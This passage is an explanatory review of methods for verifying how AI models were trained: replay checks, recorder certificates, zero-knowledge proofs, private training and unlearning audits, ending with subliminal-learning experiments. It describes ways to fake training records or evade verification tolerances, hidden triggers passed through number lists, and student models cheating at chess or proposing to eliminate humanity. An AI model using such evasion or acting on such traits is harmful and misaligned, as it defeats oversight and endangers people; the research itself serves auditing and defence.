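Few organisations could afford to repeat the training anyway. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60–120 million for a run of that size. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every developer's training would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Many developers also refuse to publish their data. An outsider therefore needs a method that costs much less than the original run and preferably keeps the data secret.

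### Replaying parts of the run

In 2021, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced Proof-of-Learning. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data the training program used between them. A verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, W₁ and W₂, loads the first, trains on the recorded data and arrives at weights Ŵ₂. Honest reruns differ a little, so the verifier accepts the segment if

distance(Ŵ₂, W₂) < ε × (average distance of Ŵ₂ and W₂ from W₁)

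In other words, the discrepancy must be small compared with how far the weights moved.

The method was meant to settle disputes over who owns a model, and it only had to stop people who use less computing power than honest training needs. Other researchers soon found that a dishonest developer could fake a plausible training history, either by choosing "random" starting weights close to the final ones or by crafting training data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction.

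Choi and colleagues addressed both tricks with a method called Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer computes a hash of the data set, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the data. The hash determines the starting weights and the order of the data. A dishonest developer can no longer tailor the data to the weights, because any change to the data unpredictably changes the starting weights and the order.

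The team also found that models briefly memorise the data they have just been trained on. A model predicts a passage unusually well at the first checkpoint after training on it, and the advantage then fades. A verifier can check for this pattern in 1% of the data, using about 1.3% of the computation of the original training, and retrain only the suspicious segments. In experiments on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, the test detected checkpoints that an attacker had spliced together from two runs.

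But checking for memorisation can only confirm that the developer used the declared data. The verifier can't test for passages it has never seen, so it must find undeclared data by retraining the segment where it was used. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The method therefore can't rule out copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the training data don't exist in advance.

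The tolerance ε is another weakness. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) chose 100 cases in which the language model Qwen3-4B correctly predicted the next token but only narrowly preferred it to the runner-up. They then altered the training updates as much as the verifier's check allowed, to make the model prefer the runner-up. Under the memorisation test, 86% of the attacks succeeded, the same share as with no check. The Proof-of-Learning distance test stopped every attack when the verifier compared weights after each step, but all the attacks succeeded in a further test with comparisons only every 2,000 steps. They treated each method as a limit on the attacker and did not run the complete protocols, so the full versions might do better.

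Ordinary benchmarks were no help. In another experiment, all ten targeted changes succeeded while the model's overall accuracy moved by 0.024 percentage points.

Su and colleagues' method compares gradients, the adjustments that training computes for the weights. They first run honest training on various GPUs, measure how much the gradients differ, and set the tolerance accordingly. Training therefore doesn't have to be deterministic. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, even with 2,000 steps between comparisons. If a committee of five replays 5% of a fine-tuning run, total computation rises by 14.3%, not counting the initial measurements. The tolerance is only as reliable as the honest runs used to set it, and the method doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser state, the running averages of past gradients that help determine the next update.

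### Training Witnesses: a recorder beside the training program

All these methods require the verifier to have suitable GPUs and access to confidential data. Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) moves the replay to the developer's own machines. A recording program runs beside the training program, immediately repeats randomly chosen steps and writes a certificate. The verifier can check the certificate on one core of an ordinary server processor.

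The system relies on commitments, short cryptographic fingerprints that fix data or weights so that nobody can change them unnoticed. Before training starts, the recorder commits to the starting weights, the optimiser state and the function that performs each update. The certificate also includes a one-time number registered with the verifier. If the developer abandons the run, that attempt counts as a failure, so the developer can't keep restarting until the random checks miss a false step.

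For every update, the recorder then does the following:

1. It fingerprints the current weights, the optimiser state and the batch of data.
2. After the training program has performed the update, it fingerprints the new weights and optimiser state.
3. It computes a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 from the records so far. If the number is at most 0.01, the recorder repeats the update with the committed function and compares the results.
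4. It signs the record, together with a hash of the previous record, and replaces its signing key.

The order of these steps matters because the result of an update is already on record by the time the developer could learn that the recorder will repeat it. The hashes and signatures link the records into a chain, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the links after it. The verifier checks the signatures, confirms that each update began where the previous one ended, and matches the released weights to a record in the chain. Without a fingerprint of the optimiser state, a dishonest developer could change that state between updates and steer the training without editing the weights.

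The recorder hashes each batch of training data as a whole, as well as every run of L consecutive tokens, where L is a fixed length. A verifier can use the hashes of these runs to check whether the training data contained a particular passage. A hospital could use this to check that a developer had left out a patient's record, but the check covers only the exact wording, because a paraphrase would have different hashes.

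#### The low-rank sketch

Fingerprinting all of a model's billions of weights at every update would slow training too much, so Liu and Sharma compress the weights first. They multiply each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix Q that has far fewer columns. This turns each row of weights into a short list of l weighted sums, called a sketch, and the recorder hashes the sketches.

Suppose the sketch of a row is a single weighted sum. Changing one weight changes the sum, but a dishonest developer could raise one weight and lower another so that the sum stays the same. With l sums there are l equations to satisfy, which takes changes to at least l + 1 weights. If δ is the change to the row, then

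δQ = 0 and δ ≠ 0 ⇒ δ has at least l + 1 non-zero entries

A change that the sketch misses must therefore alter more than one or two weights. This makes it more likely to be caught by a second check, in which the recorder compares one randomly chosen weight each time it repeats an update.

#### What a 1% replay rate catches

If the recorder replays each update with probability 0.01 and always detects a false update when it replays one, then k false updates all go undetected with probability 0.99^k. The table also gives the probabilities for a replay rate of 5%.

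| False updates | Chance that all escape at 1% | Chance that all escape at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Less than 1 in 100 billion |

Random replay therefore usually exposes tampering spread over many updates but often misses tampering confined to a few. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system almost always detected data added, removed or substituted in amounts large enough to poison a model. But Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly over the run, and a dishonest developer would have good reason to concentrate it. If a developer adds 500 undeclared documents one per update, the chance of escaping detection is 0.7%, but it rises to 95% if they add 100 in each of five updates.

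It is reasonable to assume that a replay always recognises a false update when the developer used the wrong data, because wrong data will almost always change the optimiser state, which the recorder compares in full. But in the worst case covered by the security proof, a dishonest developer keeps the optimiser state correct and changes the weights only in ways the sketch misses. If such a change affects 100 weights out of a billion, comparing one random weight will find it once in 10 million replays. With a replay rate of 1%, the recorder would catch one such update in a billion.

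Liu and Sharma searched for such changes in a model with 100 million weights, trying to alter its output on chosen text without changing the sketch. The sketch detected every altered model for which they report results. This is encouraging, but they tested one kind of attack on a small model.

#### Cost and trust

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At a replay rate of 1%, training the largest one took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is low enough for academic groups to adopt the method. Llama 3.1 405B has about 200 times as many weights as that model, so the overhead for frontier models is still uncertain.

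A more serious concern is that the recorder runs on machines the developer controls, while the security proofs assume that it runs correctly. Cryptography could in principle guarantee this, but the version with the 1.19 figure relies on obfuscation instead. Liu and Sharma scramble the recorder's code and keys to make them hard to extract or alter, and they don't claim that this is fully secure. In their red-team test, the AI coding agent Kimi K3 tried for eight hours and failed to produce a false certificate that would pass, but a company protecting a $100 million model could try much harder.

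The certificate also requires a short update function, because a long one could contain hidden training data. The certificate doesn't show where the starting weights came from, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model needs separate evidence about the original.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation as declared, without revealing anything else about its private inputs. The verifier doesn't have to trust a record of the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work for neural networks and measures how much time each step takes.

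The developer first commits to the weights and data, then expresses the training step as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. Most of the work in a network consists of adding up products, and a method called sumcheck can verify a huge sum without repeating it. Suppose the developer claims that

f(0,0) + f(0,1) + f(1,0) + f(1,1) = v

where f is a polynomial. The developer sends a polynomial in one variable, g(x), which should equal f(x,0) + f(x,1). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = v, picks a random number r, and asks the developer to prove that g(r) = f(r,0) + f(r,1). The new sum has half as many terms.

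If v is wrong, the developer can pass the first check only by sending a wrong g. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the wrong g almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random r, and the developer must then prove another false claim. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds. At the end the verifier needs just one value of f, and the commitment prevents the developer from lying about it. For operations that are not sums of products, the developer proves that every input-output pair appears in a table fixed beforehand.

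Producing this proof takes the developer a lot of computing resources. The proof must account for every intermediate value in the computation, and many systems replace the 16-bit numbers that GPUs handle best with numbers about 256 bits long. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. This fits on one GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

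That figure comes from *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for proving low-rank fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *VeriLoRA* reports proving times of two to four minutes per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran the system, they measured 38 to 327 seconds per step, depending on model size and text length. They put the slowdown for the 7-billion-weight model at 5,000 to 11,000 times.

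With that model and passages of 2,048 tokens, proving one training step took 253 seconds and checking the proof took 40 seconds. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take about 70 hours on one GPU. Even if proving a step is only 1,000 times slower than running it, running it takes about a quarter of a second, so a verifier with the data, the weights and a suitable GPU could repeat the step much faster than check its proof. Such a proof is therefore useful mainly when the developer wants to keep the data or weights secret.

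The computation needed for these proofs is falling. VFT, another fine-tuning system in Xia and colleagues' survey, needs 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and can combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. But most of these systems prove a fixed-point version of the computation, which differs slightly from the rounded arithmetic that GPUs normally use in training.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces the computation needed by proving a different claim. The developer shows that a finished checkpoint reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor chooses, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of training steps. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations take about 131 seconds to prove, a total the researchers calculated by adding benchmarks of the separate operations. The auditor gets something closer to a test result than to the proof of training that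 the system is described as, because a developer could reach the same score with undeclared data.

### A proposal for frontier training

No system described so far comes close to proving a whole frontier training run. One earlier analysis estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of such a run by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a developer could prove the run for an extra 2–10% by committing to the whole computation and proving only small samples of it.

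Before training, the developer would commit to the data, the starting weights and a precise description of one training step. During training, a GPU would compute Merkle roots for six tables of intermediate numbers in every layer. A Merkle root is a single hash that commits the developer to a whole table and lets them later prove that a revealed entry belongs to it. The auditor would also install a device that hashes the traffic between the machines. Without this independent record, the developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place.

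The auditor would then pick a step, a table and some random entries. The developer would repeat the relevant part of the step and prove that those entries follow from the committed inputs. Unlike the fine-tuning systems, this one would check the GPU's actual rounded arithmetic, so the developer would have to train deterministically.

The chance that wrong entries go undetected follows the same formula as for random replay. If 1% of the entries in a table are wrong and the auditor checks 4,605 of them, the chance of missing every wrong entry is 0.99^4605, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, that chance rises to 63%. The auditor would also check only a small fraction of the tables.

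Large deceptions about data would take only a few random checks to catch. If a developer secretly trains on twice the declared amount, half the batches will contain data outside the commitment, and seven random checks will expose this with probability 1 − 1/2⁷, or about 99%. Such checks would suit a rule that limits the total computing power used for training, since evading the rule would take large amounts of undeclared work.

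The cost figures are estimates. On a $100 million run, the 2–10% would come to $2–10 million, mostly for determinism. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues extrapolate the cost of determinism from their measurements on the 7-billion-weight model and eight GPUs. They estimate that the auditor's challenges would cost about another $326,000, assuming a proving speed they have not yet confirmed. Proving one complete training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs.

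They also estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. This timeline depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that computes the gradients, in the GPU's own arithmetic. Nobody has yet done this even for a model with a million weights, and if it turns out to be impossible, the team would have to redesign the protocol.

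The proposal does not cover mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or reinforcement learning after the initial training. Both are now common in frontier models, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard them as extensions to add later. Without them, the system could certify an early stage of many leading models but not the finished product.

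### From the certified weights to an answer

Even if a developer overcomes all this and publishes a certificate for a set of weights, a user who sends a question over the internet can't tell whether the answer came from those weights. The provider may have substituted a smaller model, or rounded the weights more coarsely to save money.

Verifiable inference addresses this problem by having the provider attach a proof that the committed weights produced this output from this prompt. If the output was sampled, the proof must also cover the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software draws.

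Proving inference takes less computation than proving training because there is no backward pass and the weights stay the same, so the provider can commit to them once. Speeds vary widely. According to Xia and colleagues' survey, one system, zkLLM, takes about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights has processed 2,048 tokens. Another, DeepProve, proves up to 86 tokens a minute for a model with 270 million weights. A company called Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4, which has 31 billion weights, on one GPU. That is faster than most people read, so the time needed to prove answers may soon stop being the main obstacle.

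Using trusted hardware is quicker. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result with a built-in key. If that software checks the hash of the weights before it answers, a user can confirm that the provider is running the certified model. The same hardware can also help check training. In one system that Xia and colleagues describe, the developer commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning, and trusted hardware later recomputes a sample of them. This system makes training take 11–36% longer.

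Users of trusted hardware must trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's isolation. Su and colleagues note that this isolation is open to attack through the processor's internal workings or the host machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that governments that distrust one another may not accept a treaty that depends on the handful of companies that make these chips.

A cryptographic proof does not rely on the chip, but users need to know exactly what it proves. Xia and colleagues tested a modified version of zkLLM and found that the proof would still pass if someone changed the weights, because the software had not tied the weights' values to the claim. They also cite a subtler trick, in which a provider chooses a large model's weights so that it does only the work of a much smaller one. A proof of inference would still be valid, even though the customer would be paying for a large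 model.

Now suppose that everything works. Let W be the weights, x the prompt, s the random seed and y the answer. The user then has good evidence for two statements:

Train(P, D) = W

Generate(W, x, s) = y

Together, the two proofs show that the declared model produced y when someone asked it x, but not that y is a correct answer. If the medical model was trained on an out-of-date dosing table, an investigator could use them to trace a wrong dose afterwards, but the proofs would not have warned the patient. Even a complete and accurate record of the training data may not reveal how the model will behave.

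A certificate of training guarantees something about every output only if the certified procedure itself restricts what the model can produce. Private training does this by limiting how much any one person's data can influence the weights, and therefore any answer computed from them.

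## Private training: a certificate about training that limits every output

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, including names and phone numbers. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the result of a computation. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006, and developers can now train language models with it. Checking whether a developer did so is a task for process assurance. If they did, the limit applies to everything the model produces.

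### What differential privacy promises

Let M be a training program that makes some random choices and returns a set of weights. Let D and D′ be two data sets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible weights,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is often called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number δ is a tiny extra probability that the factor e^ε does not cover.

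Suppose ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and one record contains a patient's nine-digit insurance number. A model trained without the record might produce the right digits once in a billion attempts. Training on the record can raise that probability to at most about 7.5 in a billion, which is e² (about 7.4) times one in a billion, plus δ.

These probabilities average over the randomness in both training and token sampling, so an unlucky training run could still produce a model that leaks the number. But the chance of getting a model that reveals the number at least 1% of the time is below one in a million, because otherwise the average would exceed the bound.

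The limit also holds for any later use of the model, including any prompt and any further training, provided nobody uses the record again. This property is called immunity to post-processing. To see why it holds, let T be a set of answers, such as all answers that contain the insurance number, and let S be the set of weights that lead to an answer in T. The probability of an answer in T is the probability that training produces weights in S, which the definition already limits. If the software draws tokens at random, the argument holds for each possible series of draws and therefore on average.

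Differential privacy therefore supports a region claim about all possible prompts without requiring anyone to analyse the network. It does not guarantee that any individual output is correct, because it bounds only the influence of each training record.

### How DP-SGD limits each record's influence

The usual method, DP-SGD, modifies the ordinary training loop. For each update, the program does the following:

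1. It selects a batch of records at random.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record. If a gradient g is longer than a fixed limit C, the program shrinks it to length C. This is called clipping, and the clipped gradient is g × min(1, C/‖g‖).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the sum. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
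4. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights as usual.

After clipping, adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Without clipping, one unusual record could have a gradient a thousand times longer than the others and stand out despite the noise.

Each update uses some of the privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, the updates' ε values add up. Developers use more precise software, called a privacy accountant, which also takes into account that outsiders don't know which updates used a given record.

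Google's VaultGemma shows the scale that private training requires. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that training took 100,000 updates, with σ of about 0.61 and an average batch of 518,000 text sequences, and ran on 2,048 of Google's own AI chips. The model has about a billion weights, so the noise in each update has a total length of about 19,000 C. The gradients of a full batch can add up to 518,000 C, but those of a batch of 1,000 could reach only 1,000 C and would disappear in the noise.

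### VaultGemma's guarantee and its price

Google released VaultGemma's 1 billion weights in September 2025. The model's privacy guarantee has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or only part of a long one.

Google's researchers also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised text from its training data. They took about a million passages, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. It reproduced none of the passages, even when they allowed 10% of a continuation to differ. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages in the same kind of test.

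Privacy made the model much worse at ordinary tasks, as this comparison by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues shows:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E: easy school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

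In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put the model roughly five years behind models trained without privacy.

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest published language model trained privately from scratch. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper about Google's software for private training, reports that the company has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights. But private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. If the original model memorised a phone number, the fine-tuned model may still reveal it.

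### Why repeated text gets little protection

The guarantee covers one sequence at a time. To remove a text that appears in ten sequences, one has to go from D to D′ in ten steps, and each step can multiply the probability by e². The total factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the δ terms grow too. For the insurance number, which a model would otherwise guess once in a billion attempts, the limits are as follows:

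| Sequences containing the number | Formal factor | Highest probability the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 133 million |
| 2 | 55 | 1 in 18 million |
| 5 | 22,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 485 million | About 1 in 2 |

The guarantee counts each copy of a document as a separate record, so with ten copies it offers practically no protection. Seven copies is realistic, because Google's sampling could put the same document into the training data up to seven times.

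These are upper limits, and the model may leak far less. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested for actual leakage using about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which has twice as many weights and was trained with a similar recipe. They couldn't confirm whether VaultGemma had trained on these passages, or how often. Still, the result suggests why Google found no leakage in a random sample of training data. Most passages in such a sample occur only once, and the guarantee is strongest for those.

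This is partly intentional. A model should learn that Paris is the capital of France because thousands of documents mention it. But a person's address can also appear on many web pages, and the training program doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better where developers know which data belong to whom. Developers usually don't know this for text collected from the web.

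### A correct proof and faulty code

The guarantee holds only if the program does what the proof assumes. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited Backpropagation Clipping, a published training method whose developers claimed ε = 0.21 for a network that recognises handwritten digits.

The audit relied on a consequence of the definition. Suppose an attacker looks at a model and guesses whether a certain record was in its training data. If the training was private, then

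true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 0.21, the attacker's chance of correctly identifying a record that was in the training data is at most about 1.23 times their chance of wrongly flagging one that wasn't, plus δ.

Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on the standard 60,000 images and another 100,000 on the same images plus one deliberately mislabelled image. They guessed that a network had been trained on the extra image whenever its error on that image fell below a threshold chosen in advance. They guessed this correctly for 4,922 networks and wrongly for 174, a ratio of 28. Even with a very generous allowance for chance, ε had to be above 2.79. That is 13 times the claimed value, and it raises the factor e^ε from 1.2 to at least 16.

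The claim was wrong because of a small mistake in the program, which divided each image's gradient by the batch size, 4,096, before clipping it. The developers' noise formula assumed that this division came after clipping, so the program added 4,096 times too little noise. The developers accepted the finding and set out to correct the code. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They estimate that 1,000 networks, or about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to refute the claim.

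This kind of audit can refute a privacy claim but can't confirm one, since a better attack might succeed where the first one failed. It also takes too many training runs to be practical for large models. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) instead check the program's internal steps. They run the program on two data sets that differ in one record and force the noisy steps to return the same values both times. Any later difference means private data have bypassed the noise. They also measure how much the record changes the input to each noisy step and compare this with the maximum the programmers declared. In 12 open-source privacy libraries, they found 13 violations that affected the guarantees.

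### Attesting private training in trusted hardware

Outsiders also need evidence that the developer ran the private program. The developer has a motive to cheat, since less noise gives a better model. Zero-knowledge proofs could provide this evidence, but *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can make private training over 1,000 times slower, even for a model with 10 million weights.

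The paper's system combines a processor that has a trusted execution environment with ordinary GPUs. The GPUs compute and clip the gradients. The trusted environment generates the noise, keeps the official copy of the weights and recomputes randomly chosen parts of the GPUs' work. Training takes 4.4–14.9% longer than ordinary DP-SGD, whereas training entirely inside the trusted environment would take eight to nine times as long.

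As with the replay methods for ordinary training, random checks can miss a few false updates, and the tolerance for rounding differences lets a cheating trainer deviate slightly without being caught. Ge and colleagues limit the total deviation that can pass within this tolerance. They also tried using forged gradients to steer training towards a non-private model. Fewer than 50 forged updates gave little or no benefit and leaked no measurable extra information, but the researchers acknowledge that other attacks might do better.

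Google already uses trusted hardware to train small models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which phones encrypt their data before uploading it. A key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, releases the decryption keys only to programs that Google has listed in a public log. Each phone checks the log before uploading, and outside experts can read the programs to check whether they provide differential privacy.

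The new system also lets Google plan in advance when to use each phone's data, which reduces the noise needed. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as well with the new model as with the old one, although its privacy budget was a third as large under zCDP, a different measure of privacy loss. Under the standard conversion, ε falls from about 8.3 to about 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The new ε is still higher than VaultGemma's, but the guarantee covers everything a device contributes rather than just one sequence.

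So far Google has trained only models with up to 10 million weights this way, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. And attestation shows only which program ran. If Google had listed a program with the batch-size mistake, the hardware would have attested that it ran, and someone would still have had to notice the mistake in the code.

### Can a developer prove that a model has forgotten a record?

Differential privacy limits a record's influence on a model in advance. Under the EU's data protection law, people can also ask a company to delete their data afterwards, when a model may already have been trained on it. The company could retrain the model without that data, but retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that adjust the existing weights instead. They judge many of these methods by how close the new weights are to those that retraining would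 have produced.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this standard is wrong, because the same weights can arise with or without the record. An update depends only on the average gradient of a batch. Two records with gradients of 1 and 5 average 3, so they give the same update as two others with gradients of 2 and 4. A developer could replace every batch in the training log that contains the deleted record with a batch that has nearly the same average, and present the unchanged model as one trained without the record. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that unlearning can be defined only for the procedure, and that a developer has to provide evidence of having carried it out.

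Later work suggests that forging a log may not be easy in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing forgeries leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest reruns, so an auditor could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly chosen record would almost never work as a replacement, though someone could deliberately construct a record that does.

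These findings make a replayed log better evidence, but a definition based on the weights alone still fails. This is especially clear with DP-SGD, because its normally distributed noise can in principle take any value, so either data set could have produced any set of weights. Only the probabilities differ, and they are properties of the training procedure.

Certified unlearning builds on this idea by requiring the unlearning procedure to produce models with nearly the same probabilities as retraining without the deleted records, within limits set by ε and δ. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test such claims by running the whole procedure many times. In each run they add a random half of some candidate batches to the training data, have the algorithm unlearn them, and then guess from the final model which ones they had added. For two methods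 with mathematical guarantees, the resulting lower bounds on ε were very small. For popular methods without guarantees, such as extra training on the remaining data, the lower bounds often exceeded 50. An ε of 50 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so those methods had barely hidden the deleted data.

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, propose defining unlearning by a model's outputs instead. A model counts as having unlearned the deleted data if someone who sees only its output for a record can tell almost nothing about whether the record was drawn from the remaining data or from a mixture of the remaining and deleted data. An auditor can check this without training a second model.

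This definition suits someone who worries about what the model might reveal. It doesn't help someone who objects to the company using the record at all, because a model could meet it without being changed. Checking a model also requires the original data, so somebody has to keep a copy of the records the company was supposed to delete.

### Private models can still be wrong

Differential privacy connects training to outputs so well because it has an exact definition and concerns the influence of training data. Clipping and noise control that influence directly at every update. Developers have no comparable operation that limits false or harmful outputs.

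Private training can make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and used an automated method to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although OpenAI had released it before the Wikipedia articles existed.

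VaultGemma and Gemma 3 also differ in ways unrelated to privacy, so a second experiment is more informative. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on new articles about AI, with and without privacy. Without privacy, 37.7% of the model's claims on those topics were correct. With ε = 8, 31.6% were correct, slightly below the 32.9% before fine-tuning. The noise spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones, so the model tends to say something false when it hasn't learned a fact.

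A private model can still learn a false claim that appears in many documents, such as the out-of-date dosing table if it is on hundreds of web pages, just as it learns any other common claim. It can also learn text that someone plants in many documents on purpose. With ε = 2, the formal factor for 100 planted records is e²⁰⁰, so the guarantee places no practical limit on their combined effect.

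## Harmless-looking training data that changes behaviour

Experiments since 2025 have shown that a model can behave badly even if its developer proves exactly which data and code produced it, and an auditor reads all the data and finds nothing false, private or malicious. Training on lists of numbers has given models a preference for owls, and training on insecure code has turned a polite assistant into one that recommends violence.

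### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment used copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

1. They told the teacher that it loved owls, using a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation).
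2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They threw out every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the owl prompt, on the remaining numbers.

The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Control students, trained on numbers from a model without the owl prompt, did so 12% of the time. The training was otherwise the same, so the difference must have come from the teacher's prompt. Students also picked up harmful traits. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one proposed eliminating humanity.

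More complicated behaviour can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on these teachers' number lists answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, but none of the prompts with men's names or no names. The students' data contained no names and no French, so an auditor could not have found the trigger or the behaviour there. In another test, the teacher was steered to cheat at computer chess. Students trained on its numbers cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

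These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone. A student that saw only the numbers needed 50 times as much data to pick up the habit of answering in French, and it never did so on more than 17% of the relevant prompts.

### Why filtering does not remove the trait

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its preference for owls is a, its score for some number is a + b, and both weights start at 0. The teacher's a has been raised to 1, so its number score is also 1. The student trains only to match that number score. Both weights affect the score equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training data never mentioned owls. If the student were a different model whose number score was b − a, training on the same data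 would lower a, and the student's preference for owls would fall.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d, and let the matrix J describe how strongly each weight affects each output on the training inputs. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce its squared error, its weights change by s = ηJᵀJd, and therefore

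s · d = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are about. Deleting every mention of owls changes J but not the sign of the result.

As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, the theorem guarantees only the first step from a shared start, whereas real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer runs on small networks. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student learned only to copy three spare outputs, which had no role in the task, using images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of digits, compared with 10% for guessing. On average, 78% of its updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When the researchers removed the part of the updates that pointed that way, accuracy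 fell to 10%, but the student copied the spare outputs as well as before.

In language models, the trait seems to pass from teacher to student as a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt about loving an animal acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they cancelled the vector while the teacher was generating the training numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

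### Replications and limits

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with three smaller models. The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. One Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But for elephants, dogs and tigers, Qwen students named the teacher's animal less often than the controls did.

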